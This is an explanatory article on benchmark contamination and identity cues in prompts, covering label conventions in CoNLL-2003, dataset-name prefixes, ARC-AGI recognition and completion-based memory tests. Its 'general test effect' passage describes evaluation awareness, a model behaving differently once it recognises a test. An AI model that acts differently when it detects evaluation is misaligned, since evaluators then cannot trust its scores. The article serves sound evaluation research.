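# Benchmark-identity cues in prompts: testing whether a model scores higher because it knows which dataset it is being tested on

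## How knowing the benchmark could raise a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with reference answers that researchers use to score and compare models. In many benchmarks, the answer to each item is a label from a short list of categories. Human annotators assign the reference labels, following annotation guidelines, which are written instructions for handling awkward cases. A model scores well if its labels match theirs.

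Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, answers or documentation in a model's training data. It can raise a score because the model may recall an answer it is supposed to work out. If the prompt (the text that the model receives) reveals which benchmark an item comes from, a model whose training data included that benchmark may draw on what it recalls and score higher than it would on the same task in ordinary use.

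A benchmark-identity cue is anything in a prompt that reveals which benchmark an item comes from. A stated cue gives this information outright, for instance through the benchmark's name, the item's number or the split (the training, development or test portion of the data). With an inferred cue, the model has to work out the identity from the format, the set of labels, the wording, file names or the subject matter. Inferred cues are harder to remove than a name because some of them are part of the task.

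### One word, several reasonable answers

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. The Conference on Natural Language Learning ran a competition on it in 2003, and its dataset, CoNLL-2003, became the best-known benchmark for the task. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes the English part, which consists of Reuters news stories from 1996. Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled the names by hand as persons (PER), locations (LOC), organisations (ORG) or miscellaneous names (MISC). The training set has 14,987 sentences and the test set has 3,684.

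The training set's first sentence is "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb". "EU" is clearly an organisation, but "German" is harder to label. Someone who has only the list of four labels could choose location, because the word points to Germany, or organisation, because the German government presumably made the call. They could also leave the word unmarked if they don't count an adjective as a name. The reference answer is MISC. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder explain that the annotators mostly followed conventions from an earlier series of competitions, the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), and used MISC for every name that the other three labels leave out, including adjectives like "Italian" and events like the 1000 Lakes Rally.

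This is a label convention, a labelling rule that one benchmark follows and another reasonable annotator might not. Other annotation schemes do treat such adjectives differently. The MUC rules, as given in *Named Entity Task Definition* (1995), leave adjectival forms of place names untagged, so "American exporters" gets no tag, although "U.S." in "U.S. exporters" is a location. OntoNotes, a later and larger corpus, has a separate label for nationalities. Its documentation, *OntoNotes Release 5.0* from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), lists NORP for nationalities and for religious or political groups, and GPE for countries, cities and states, but the list doesn't specify which of the two an adjective takes. Brunstein's *Annotation Guidelines for Answer Types* (2002), written for an earlier scheme that also has a NORP label, specifies that "American" is NORP and "America" is GPE, whatever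 the context. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CLEANCONLL*, used OntoNotes' NORP label to find the adjectives that CoNLL-2003 puts under MISC. So in OntoNotes "German" should be NORP. In the Automatic Content Extraction programme (ACE), however, "American" in "the American people" is a GPE, like the country itself, according to LDC's *ACE English Entity Guidelines v6.6* (2008).

One such rule can move a score a good deal. The measure for CoNLL-2003 is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the names a model marks that are correct) with recall R (the share of the reference names that it finds):

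F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A name counts only if it matches the reference exactly. The lamb sentence contains three reference names: EU, German and British. A model that marks both adjectives as locations gets one of the three right, so P and R are both 1/3 and F1 is 33%. A model that skips the adjectives has P = 1 and R = 1/3, so its F1 is 50%. A model that applies the rule gets 100%, even if it is no better at interpreting the sentence than the others.

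That sentence has unusually many adjectives, but Rücker and Akbik's work suggests how large the effect is over the whole corpus. They relabelled CoNLL-2003 by linking names to Wikipedia articles and deriving each label from the kind of thing the article described. This made "Serbian" in "Serbian President" a location, and "Italian" in "Italian team mate" an organisation (the Italian football team). They then switched such adjectives back to MISC, because CoNLL-2003 consistently labels them that way. The relabelling changed 14.9% of the original labels before this switch and 7.0% after it, so this convention determines roughly 8 in every 100 labels. For comparison, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, ran three of the best systems on the original test set and got F1 scores within one point of each other (93.64 to 94.44).

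Rueda and colleagues describe more rules like this. A national sports team that goes by its country's name is labelled a location, but a local team that goes by its city's name is labelled an organisation. "UK-US", in a headline about aviation talks, is labelled a single miscellaneous name. In 41 fixtures of the form "Anaheim at Buffalo", the annotators marked the second team as a location, and the same habit appears in the training, development and test data. A model could learn this habit from labelled examples, but it probably couldn't infer it from a good understanding of English alone.

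### What the name adds

If the prompt names CoNLL-2003, a model that remembers the dataset's rules can tell that "German" should be labeled MISC, which the sentence alone left unclear. The name doesn't help a model with no memory of the dataset. Listing the labels helps less than the name does for a model that knows the rules. As *GoLLIE* (2023) points out, "miscellaneous" in CoNLL-2003 covers whatever the dataset's other categories leave out, so the word has no fixed meaning that a model could apply without knowing the dataset's rules.

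The list of labels in a prompt can reveal the benchmark even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (2024) includes such a prompt for CoNLL-2003. The model is given an instruction to find the named entities in a sentence, the options person, location, organization and miscellaneous, and a quote from a Welsh farmers' leader speaking on BBC radio. Those four options, together with a piece of old newswire, may well be enough for a model to recognise the source. *Beyond Boundaries* (2024) reports a related problem from training. When all the prompts from one dataset carried the same list of labels, the models memorised the list instead of learning what the labels meant, so the researchers began to vary the number and order of the labels.

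Researchers also worry that models may recognize other kinds of data. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, renamed variables, slightly altered the numbers and removed identifying columns before writing its prompts. It then searched the models' answers for the names of the original sources, in case the models had still recognized the data.

### What the models of 2023 remembered

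The classic demonstration that models remember CoNLL-2003 comes from Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), whose *NLP Evaluation in trouble* printed output from ChatGPT and two coding assistants, WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot. They asked ChatGPT for the first instances of the CoNLL-2003 training split. It produced the lamb sentence word by word, with each word's grammatical and entity tags, including MISC for "German". They prompted WizardCoder with a code comment that named the dataset. The Copilot example doesn't name the dataset and gives only the file's layout, starting with the marker that opens a document.

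All three systems reproduced the opening lines perfectly. Sainz and colleagues were not surprised, because people had uploaded the complete dataset to GitHub several times. For copyright reasons, the official CoNLL-2003 task page, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, provides only the annotations, and readers have to get the Reuters stories separately.

The demonstration was narrow evidence about scores even in 2023. It covers a few lines at the top of the training file, which may be the most copied lines in the dataset, and it includes no test sentences and no measurement of accuracy. It does show that a model can memorize a benchmark's text and labels and reproduce them when given the benchmark's name.

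Newer work has linked memory to the answers a model gives in a prediction task. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed every example of one class from a prompt containing tabular data, then asked for predictions on rows of that class. A system that learns only from the prompt can't give a label it has never seen, and the conventional methods scored zero. The language model recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, breast cancer and iris, and to a large extent for two more, so it must have known them already. The result doesn't show whether it remembered the actual rows or just knew which measurements go with which kind of iris, and that difference matters when interpreting a score.

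### Three routes from cue to score

**Item recall** is answering from memory of the specific item. The model has seen the lamb sentence with its labels and reproduces them. Sainz and colleagues call the underlying problem annotation contamination. They argue that exposure to the test split invalidates an experiment completely, while exposure to the training split invalidates only the claim that the model managed the task with few or no examples. It is less clear what the benchmark's name adds, because the sentence alone may trigger the memory. The name could still help, for example if the model has seen the same sentence under several labelling schemes and needs to pick one. Item recall predicts no gain on unseen items, because the model has no memory of them.

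**Convention recall** is answering from memory of the benchmark's labelling rules. Given a new headline about French ministers and a Polish proposal, plus the name CoNLL-2003, a model that recalls the rule will mark both adjectives MISC. The gain should carry over to unseen items, provided that their annotators used the same rules. It should also be concentrated in labels on which schemes disagree. The benchmark's name can't help much with "Peter Blackburn", the byline under the lamb story, because any scheme would label it a person.

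Convention recall can affect a benchmark even if its owners keep every test item secret. Sainz and colleagues treat guideline contamination as a separate type, and note that guidelines are often free to read online even where the data require a paid licence, as with the ACE 2005 corpus. A model can also know about a dataset without being able to recite it. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), Qwen2.5-32b could describe the contents and uses of Adult, a well-known tabular dataset, but failed to reproduce its column names.

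The closest thing to an experiment on convention recall is *UniversalNER* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which sought the effect deliberately. The researchers trained a model on many named entity datasets, some of which contradict each other. ACE, for instance, counts pronouns such as "she" as persons, and MultiNERD does not. To deal with these conflicts, they added a field with the dataset's name to each prompt. Compared with training on the ordinary prompt, this raised F1 on most of the datasets, and raised it more where a dataset shared labels with others. Excluding rare labels, whose results were erratic, the only labels to gain more than ten points were FACILITY (22.0) and TIME (12.4), both of which have conflicting definitions in different datasets.

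One would expect that pattern if the model recalls the rules when it sees the name. But Zhou and colleagues taught their model to use the name, and they compared two ways of training. A direct test would give one finished model the same items with and without the name. Their result makes it plausible that a general-purpose model could learn to do something similar from web text, but it doesn't show that any such model has.

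**A general test effect** is a change in effort or format when a model takes the prompt for a test. It depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it knows which test it is taking. Such a model might reason for longer, check its work, or give its answer in the bare form that scoring programs expect. The effect should help equally on old and unseen items, since any sign of a test could trigger it. It looks weak for the adjectives in CoNLL-2003, because extra care won't reveal what the annotators in Antwerp decided about "German". It could matter more for a long calculation, or for a benchmark whose scoring program rejects correct answers in the wrong format.

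| Route | Items seen in training | Unseen items, same rules | Where the gain should gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall | Gain | No gain | Items whose answers the model has memorised |
| Convention recall | Gain | Gain | Labels on which schemes disagree |
| General test effect | Gain | Gain | Items where effort or answer format matters |

If the gain from a cue disappears on unseen items, item recall probably explains it. If the gain persists, it could come from convention recall or a general test effect, and telling them apart requires other evidence, such as which labels improved.

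A model may have memorised that the word "German" goes with MISC without having learned any rule about adjectives. That association would help with new sentences about Germany, so it counts as convention recall, but it is very shallow because it wouldn't help with a nationality that the old data never mention. Rücker and Akbik guarded against this sort of memory when they searched CoNLL-2003 for labelling errors. They sorted the names into 20 batches, trained a model for each batch on sentences that contained none of its names, and tested the model on the sentences that contained them.

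### Why the gain is hidden

A score counts right answers without separating those the model remembered from those it got by reading the text. It also doesn't show what the prompt contained. Zhou and colleagues report an F1 of 93.30 on CoNLL-2003 for their model after training on labelled data. Their paper states that the prompt in this setting includes the dataset's name, and that they leave the name out when they test on unfamiliar datasets. A reader of the paper can allow for this difference, but someone who sees only the 93.30 in a table of results can't.

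Users' prompts, meanwhile, carry no benchmark name. A company that wants the names out of a pile of contracts doesn't write "CoNLL-2003" at the top, and its contracts look nothing like Reuters copy from 1996. It may not want "German" filed under miscellaneous either. Whatever part of the score depended on the cue is then missing, and the company is unlikely to notice, since it has no reference labels to check against. (Whether the part due to convention recall counts as inflation at all is a matter of dispute, because following the benchmark's rules is arguably what the benchmark asks for.)

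The same gain can distort a comparison between models. Suppose one model has memorized the CoNLL-2003 labeling rules, and another hasn't but understands the text slightly better. Leading systems score less than a point apart, and a single convention governs about 8 labels in 100, so the model that memorized the rules could easily score higher.

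## Listing the cues a prompt contains

To find out whether a cue raised a score, one first needs to know which cues the model received. These cues are in the rendered prompt, the full text that evaluation software sends after inserting an item into a template. The test's settings are a less reliable source. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task*, a guide to a widely used evaluation program, includes an example configuration for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The configuration contains the dataset's name, the split and the names of the columns to read, but the model receives only "Question:", the problem, and "Answer:". The template can also lack text that the model receives, because the program usually draws any worked examples (solved items that come before the real one) from the dataset as it runs. The option `--write_out` prints finished prompts for inspection.

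The next step is to read several of these prompts in full, including any system message (standing instructions that come before the user's text). For each possible cue, the record should give the exact characters, the kind of cue, whether it comes from the template or the item, and whether the model or the scoring program needs it. Each template cue needs only one entry because it is the same in every prompt, but item cues vary, so reading one prompt isn't enough. The record should also include the order of the answer options, which is easy to overlook.

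Whoever lists the cues has to read the prompt character by character. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found a literal placeholder in the answer template of a benchmark called CyberMetric. It kept four of the ten models from answering properly: two returned mostly empty answers, one copied the placeholder, and one continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the researchers deleted it. The placeholder had nothing to do with recognising the benchmark, but someone who removed it together with the benchmark's name could easily attribute the change in scores to the name.

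### Three default templates

EvalScope's *LLM Benchmarks* lists the tests that the open-source program supports and gives the default prompt template for each. The CoNLL-2003 template describes the model as a named entity recognition system, lists the entity types, specifies XML-style tags around each name and ends with the text to process, but it doesn't name the benchmark. EvalScope uses the same wording for datasets of tweets, genes and anatomical terms, so the wording reveals at most which software is running the test. The stronger cues are the parts that vary between datasets, which here are the list of entity types, the old Reuters sentence to be tagged and, by default, five worked examples.

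Those examples need their own entry because they can teach a label convention directly. If one of them tags "Italian" as miscellaneous, a model that has never seen CoNLL-2003 can copy the rule, so a higher score isn't evidence that it remembers the dataset. The list of types isn't unique to CoNLL-2003 either, since EvalScope also supports FinNER, a set of financial agreements with the same four categories.

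The default templates for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) differ between the 2024 and 2025 problems. The 2024 prompt gives the question, then asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer within `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. GSM8K prompts end with the same line, so it suggests a maths test without revealing which one. The 2025 prompt puts a differently worded request before the question and a reminder after it. Anyone who uses these defaults to look for contamination by comparing the two years' scores is therefore also comparing two templates.

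C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, has a more distinctive header. Its first line translates roughly as "The following is a single-answer multiple-choice question about accounting in China", with the subject changing from item to item. A model that has seen many C-Eval prompts could plausibly recognise this line before it reaches the question. The header for C-MMLU, a similar collection, is a plain request to answer the question below.

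### The cues in order

The table below lists the cues from most to least explicit. Some examples come from T5, the Google model introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Others come from SenseBench, a program that tests whether models can tell which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues describe it in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026). The file path comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects.

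| Cue | Real example | Can it go without changing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark name | "cola sentence:", at the start of T5's input for CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability | Yes |
| Split | The training split, in the request to ChatGPT to recite CoNLL-2003 | Yes |
| Item number | senseval2.d000.s003.t009, for one word in SenseBench's data | Yes, if the log keeps it |
| Marker string in the files | The canary, a unique and improbable string in the data that SenseBench uses | Yes |
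| Template header | C-Eval's opening line about exam questions in China | Yes, with a plain instruction in its place |
| Answer-format marker | `\boxed{}` in the AIME prompts | Only if the scoring program changes with it |
| Label set | Person, location, organisation, miscellaneous | No, though new names and definitions can disguise it |
| Column names | "sentence1:" and "sentence2:" in T5's input for STS-B, a test of sentence similarity | Usually, by rewording |
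| File path | astropy/modeling/separable.py, in a SWE-bench task | Only by renaming the file wherever the code refers to it |
| Question style | ARC-AGI's puzzles, as grids of integers | Rarely, because the style is mostly the task itself |

Some of these cues normally stay out of the prompt. The SenseBench item number, which identifies a document, a sentence and a word, is kept in the program's records and not shown to the model. In coding benchmarks, an item number that does reach the model can elicit a memorised fix, even though the number is short. The canary is a string meant to let developers find benchmark files in their training data and let anyone flag a model that reproduces it. It would enter a prompt only if someone pasted in the part of the file that contains it.

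A split named "train" has not necessarily been used to train any model, because people who upload a dataset often give its only split that name. For example, EvalScope by default scores AIME-2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on splits named "train".

Answer-format markers are the riskiest cues to delete because the scoring program uses them to find the answer in the model's reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three answer-extraction rules to the same set of replies, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. If a score drops after someone deletes `\boxed{}` from the prompt, the scoring program may have missed correct answers. It is probably best to leave the marker in place while testing other cues. If it has to change, someone should check by hand that the program still reads the new replies correctly.

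Labels are difficult for a different reason, because they define what the model has to do. To stop its model from learning dataset-specific habits, *Beyond Boundaries* had experts compare labels that shared a name but covered different things, then split those labels and gave each part an unambiguous name. Renaming labels this way in an evaluation prompt would hide the familiar list of labels. It might also explain the labelling convention to a model that didn't know it, making the prompt easier as well as less recognisable.

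### Recognition from a grid of integers

The cue in the bottom row of the table led to one of the clearest known cases of recognition, though it may look too faint to matter. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as integers.

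*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from late 2025. The prompt did not name the benchmark or mention colours, but the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI does use green for 3 and magenta for 6. Nothing in the integers themselves suggests those colours, and neither do other familiar numberings. Computer terminals number green 2 and magenta 5, and resistor bands use orange for 3 and blue for 6.

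Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had seen enough ARC data to recognise it from the structure and format of its two-dimensional integer arrays. That seems right, though the published evidence is one short excerpt. Deleting a benchmark's name and every other word associated with it may therefore not hide its identity.

Chollet and colleagues believe that this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but they write that they "cannot precisely quantify the magnitude of this effect". Knowing the colours doesn't directly help, because the answer is itself a grid of integers. Any advantage would have to come from what the model had learned about ARC puzzles along with the colours. Measuring it would require scores on the same puzzles in a form that the model doesn't recognise, and their report has no such comparison.

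Any advantage probably didn't come from recalling specific puzzles, because ARC Prize scores models on puzzles it doesn't publish (though some have passed through companies' servers during testing, so a leak is possible). The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can instead have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, repeating this until the training data cover most of what the test could contain. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. For the third, it gave each game a four-character identifier and kept the longer working names private because they could reveal what the player has to do.

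### Dataset names as deliberate inputs

At the other end of the table, researchers have long put dataset names into a model's input on purpose, so that one model can serve datasets with different rules. In Chinese word segmentation, for example, the text has no spaces between words, and annotators disagree about where the boundaries fall. *Effective Neural Solution for Multi-Criteria Word Segmentation* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives the sentence "Li Le reaches Benz Inc". The PKU corpus splits the surname from the given name and "Benz" from "Inc", while the MSR corpus keeps each full name as one word. Both choices are reasonable, as with the competing labels for "German".

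He et al. trained one model on eight corpora, marking the start and end of every sentence with the name of its corpus. The model's average F1 was 95.73, against 95.08 for models trained on each corpus separately. Some of this gain comes from the additional data, and the study didn't test a joint model without the markers, so the figures don't isolate the markers' effect. They show that one model can follow several incompatible standards when the input specifies which one to use.

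Work on parsing came closer to isolating the identifier. A treebank is a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, and a parser is a program that produces such structures for new sentences. Stymne, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2018), in *Parser Training with Heterogeneous Treebanks*, trained parsers on 24 treebanks in nine languages. Their parser represents each word as a list of numbers, to which they added 12 that stood for the treebank:

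x_i = e(w_i) ∘ BiLSTM(ch_1:m) ∘ tb(w_i)

Here e(w_i) represents the word, the middle term represents its spelling, tb(w_i) is the treebank embedding (the 12 added numbers), and ∘ joins the lists end to end. The parser learns the embedding during training. The parser's score is the percentage of words it attaches to the right word with the right grammatical relation. Parsers trained on single treebanks averaged 81.4. Pooling each language's treebanks raised the average to 82.7, and adding the identifier to the pooled data raised it to 84.9.

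Stymne and colleagues also used an extra test set that had no training data of its own, so they had to choose which treebank's identifier to supply. With the same Finnish model and the same sentences, the score was 80.9 with one identifier and 53.1 with the other. In Russian the scores were 78.0 and 66.4, while in Italian the choice made less than a point of difference. The Finnish identifier that led to the score of 53.1 worked well on sentences from its own treebank, where the model scored 80.6. A pooled Finnish model with no identifier scored 73.0 on the extra test set, about 20 points higher than the model given that identifier.

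Labelling rules explain only part of that gap. The treebanks nominally share one scheme, Universal Dependencies, but differ in both annotation style and content. The weaker Finnish treebank, for instance, consists entirely of grammar examples. In Swedish, however, two treebanks treat relative clauses differently. Stymne and colleagues examined the errors there by hand and found that the identifier let the parser learn each treebank's style. The follow-up parser in *82 Treebanks, 34 Models* (2018) used the same technique on a larger scale.

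T5 brought the practice to a general text model. Every input began with a short prefix that specified the task, and for many tasks the prefix was a dataset's name. T5's input for MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, has the form "mnli premise: … hypothesis: …". A list of T5-style templates on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives "cb premise: … hypothesis: …" for CommitmentBank, a smaller dataset for the same task. The two templates differ only in the dataset's name.

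A prefix can also signal the expected form of an answer. Most similarity scores in STS-B go up in steps of 0.2, so the researchers rounded them to the nearest step before training. T5 therefore learned to answer "2.6" rather than "2.57" after the prefix "stsb". *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* also reports that changing a prefix's wording had limited impact. This is unsurprising, since T5 learns each prefix during training and almost any consistent string should work. The finding doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the name from a trained model's prompts.

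The dataset field that Zhou and colleagues added to their entity prompts follows the same practice. It was meant to resolve conflicts between datasets, such as ACE's annotators applying the label FACILITY even to pronouns like "it" when OntoNotes' annotators did not. Like the older systems, it is limited as evidence about general-purpose models, because developers trained these systems on what each identifier meant. A general-purpose model would have to learn this from its training text.

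### Keeping the record

A list of cues is useful only if it stays attached to the prompt it describes. SenseBench does this by storing its prompt templates in a registry that nobody can edit. Each template has a permanent identifier and fixes the instructions, the amount of surrounding text, the order of the options, the details shown with each option and the form of the answer. Any change creates a new template with a new identifier. Philippov and colleagues treat two accuracies as comparable only if they were measured with the same template.

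The program also saves the prompt and raw reply for every item, along with the model version, the date, and a fingerprint of the dataset, so readers can see exactly what the model was sent. Whenever someone changes the code, an automatic check rescores the saved replies and confirms that the accuracy still matches the published figure.

One prompt that Philippov and colleagues print contains cues to the benchmark's identity without naming it. The prompt asks for the sense of "fields" in a passage about church bells in an English village. Its instructions mention WordNet, the dictionary that supplies the senses, and each option carries a WordNet code such as `field%1:15:00::`. The model has to answer with the option's number, so removing the codes wouldn't change how answers are scored. The registry's minimal prompt omits the codes, but it also omits the surrounding text and the synonyms,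 so comparing the two prompts wouldn't isolate the codes' effect.

The order of the options is a less visible cue. The prompt lists the senses from most to least frequent, and a baseline that always picks the most frequent sense gets 61.6% of the items right. A model that has learned WordNet's ordering could use it when the sentence doesn't make the sense clear. Philippov and colleagues ran a control with the options in random order and concluded that the ordering doesn't explain their results.

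The registry doesn't list identity cues, but such a list would be easy to add to each template's entry. The template can't change, so its cues need marking only once, and the item cues can be marked in the saved prompts. For models that run on a company's servers, the log may still be incomplete, because the company can add its own instructions after the prompt arrives.

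## Testing whether the model remembers the benchmark

A benchmark's name can only help a model that has learned something about that benchmark, so it makes sense to test the model's memory before comparing prompts. Most memory tests check whether the model remembers particular items. They can help show whether item recall could plausibly explain a gain, but they are much less useful for showing whether the model remembers the labelling rules.

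The tests also differ in the access they need. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask a model to finish an item or recite one. A statistical test of a whole dataset needs the probabilities the model assigns to text, and companies often keep those private.

### Completing items with and without the name

In the best-known completion test, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first part of a benchmark item and asked for the rest. For each item, they used a "guided" prompt that named the dataset and split, and a "general" prompt that named neither. If the guided completions were closer to the real text, they took this as a sign that the model had seen the split in training.

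They used seven datasets: film reviews (IMDB), news stories (AG News), business reviews (Yelp), two sets of sentence pairs that test inference (RTE and WNLI), and two sets of summaries (SAMSum and XSum). They drew ten random items from each training split and ten from each test split, or from the validation split if the test labels weren't public. If an item had a label, both prompts usually included it.

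One of their measures of closeness was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the common form of the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." The reference sentence paired with this text is "The cat waited at the top." With the guided prompt, GPT-4 reproduced the reference exactly, which scores 1. With the general prompt, it wrote a 15-word sentence about the cat being at the top of the tree after the chase. That sentence shares five words with the six-word reference, so it scores 10/21, or 0.48.

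Golchin and Surdeanu averaged the scores over the ten items, then randomly resampled the results 10,000 times (a bootstrap) to estimate how easily chance could produce the difference. Two human experts also read the guided completions and judged a split contaminated if they found at least one exact copy or two near copies among the ten. The table gives the ROUGE-L averages for the test and validation splits, with an asterisk for a significant gain.

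| Dataset | GPT-4, general | GPT-4, guided | Judged contaminated? | GPT-3.5, general | GPT-3.5, guided | Judged contaminated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.16 | 0.16 | No | 0.13 | 0.14 | No |
| AG News | 0.16 | 0.37* | Yes | 0.10 | 0.20* | No |
| Yelp | 0.15 | 0.16 | No | 0.11 | 0.14* | No |
| RTE | 0.31 | 0.34 | No | 0.23 | 0.31 | No |
| WNLI | 0.36 | 0.63* | Yes | 0.32 | 0.42* | No |
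| SAMSum | 0.12 | 0.15 | No | 0.13 | 0.17 | No |
| XSum | 0.23 | 0.38* | Yes | 0.18 | 0.23 | Yes |

GPT-4's score rose from 0.36 to 0.63 on WNLI and from 0.16 to 0.37 on AG News, but stayed at 0.16 on IMDB. It rose significantly only where the judges found copies. In one case, GPT-4 was given the start of a review from IMDB's training split and reproduced the remaining 90 or so words.

To check that copies are a reliable sign, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on items from three splits that the judges had found clean. The model then produced at least one exact copy from each split. However, the training text gave the dataset's title and split with each item, so the model could learn the link between name and item that the guided prompt relies on. Web pages that contain the dataset may not give its name next to every item.

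### Whether only contamination can explain a gain

Golchin and Surdeanu compare two prompts that differ in their instructions as well as in the dataset and split names. They treat the names as the only difference when they argue that "the improvement can only be explained by contamination". For AG News, the guided prompt also includes instructions to finish the item exactly as it appeared in the dataset and to rely only on the original form, while the general prompt calls for an ending that fits the label. Given the general prompt, a model might write its own ending even if it remembers the item.

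GPT-3.5's results don't fit the inference well. Its ROUGE-L rose significantly on six of the 14 splits (both splits of AG News, Yelp and WNLI), but the judges found none of the six contaminated. They flagged only XSum's test split, where ROUGE-L did not rise significantly. Ten items is a small sample, and GPT-3.5 may have remembered other items, or fragments too short to count. Still, Golchin and Surdeanu acknowledge that overlap can rise without anything that a human would call a match. Their alternative method, in which GPT-4 looked for copies, agreed with the judges on 27 of the 28 combinations of model and split, while the ROUGE-L comparison agreed on 20.

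The name may instead have led the model to imitate the dataset's style. In WNLI, for example, the second sentence typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. A model that has learned this pattern and is given the label has few plausible completions left. When Golchin and Surdeanu supplied the wrong label for the item about the tree, GPT-4 wrote "The dog waited at the top." By the formula above, that scores 0.83 against the reference despite naming the wrong animal. The general completion named the right animal and scored 0.48. A model could therefore gain a lot of overlap, and sometimes an exact match, from having learned what WNLI sentences look like. That would still be memory of the benchmark, but closer to convention recall than to item recall.

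In other cases the name may not matter. In *PaCoST*, Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) ran the guided test on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that came out after the two models they tested, Llama 2 and Mistral. Neither model could have remembered it, yet all four results were significant, with p-values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work.) The rest of the guided wording is therefore a likelier cause than the name. To isolate the effect of the name, both prompts would need the same demanding wording and differ only in the name.

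The gains have also proved hard to reproduce. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, ran the test unchanged on GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, again with ten items per split. They found no copies and no significant gain for GPT-4 on AG News (p = 0.10). Across all three models, only three of 39 comparisons reached significance, and chance would produce about two. None of those three came with a copied item, and the only exact copy was on a split with no significant gain. Changes in the models may explain some of this, but with ten items it is hard to tell a change from noise.

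Even if the inference were sound, Golchin and Surdeanu measured only the overlap between two texts. They didn't test whether GPT-4 classifies AG News stories more accurately when the prompt names AG News, and the prompt already gave it the category. Their gains show that a stated cue can change what a model writes, and perhaps that it can help the model recall an item from the dataset. They don't show how much the cue affects accuracy, if at all.

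### Endings that a model can guess

Counting only exact copies removes much of the ambiguity, but a model can sometimes produce one by guessing. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave seven open models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words in a maths problem, without naming the benchmark, and checked whether they continued it correctly. Some of the problems came from the 2026 AIME, which was held after all seven models were trained, so any correct continuation of those was a guess.

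Given 40% or 60% of the text of an AIME problem, no model reproduced the rest exactly. Given 80%, the models did so in 6.2% of attempts on the 2026 problems. AIME problems often end with a short request like "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete. A looser criterion, a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75, produced false alarms even at 60%.

On MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also met the looser criterion more often when fewer words remained, on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left and 5.5% with 25 or more. Anand compared each completion with the endings of other problems to check whether the benchmark's general style could explain such matches. Style accounted for only 21% of them. Most of the short matches seemed to come from the problem itself, for example when its last words repeated a quantity defined earlier. Style may therefore matter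 less for maths than for WNLI, where it explains the results well, although these maths prompts did not include a benchmark name that could evoke a style.

One remedy is to give the same item to models from other families. If they complete it too, the ending is probably predictable. This adjustment cut the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and left the models from other families below 2%. The adjustment could also hide real memorization, because a benchmark that is widespread on the web may be in every family's training data. Anyone repeating Golchin and Surdeanu's comparison today could follow Anand's recommendations, which are to give the model at most 60% of the text, leave at least about 15 words to complete, prefer exact matches, and run the same test on problems newer than the model.

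### Recalling a fix from an item number

A fixed prompt may miss a memory that another prompt would bring out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a much more persistent search for such memories. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers checked for fairness. In each task, a model receives a bug report and the project's code and has to write the fix.

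For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the item number, the bug report, the reference fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, it could rewrite the instructions and the question, supply the opening words of the other model's reply, and adjust its approach based on what had worked. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have leaked them, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples before publication.

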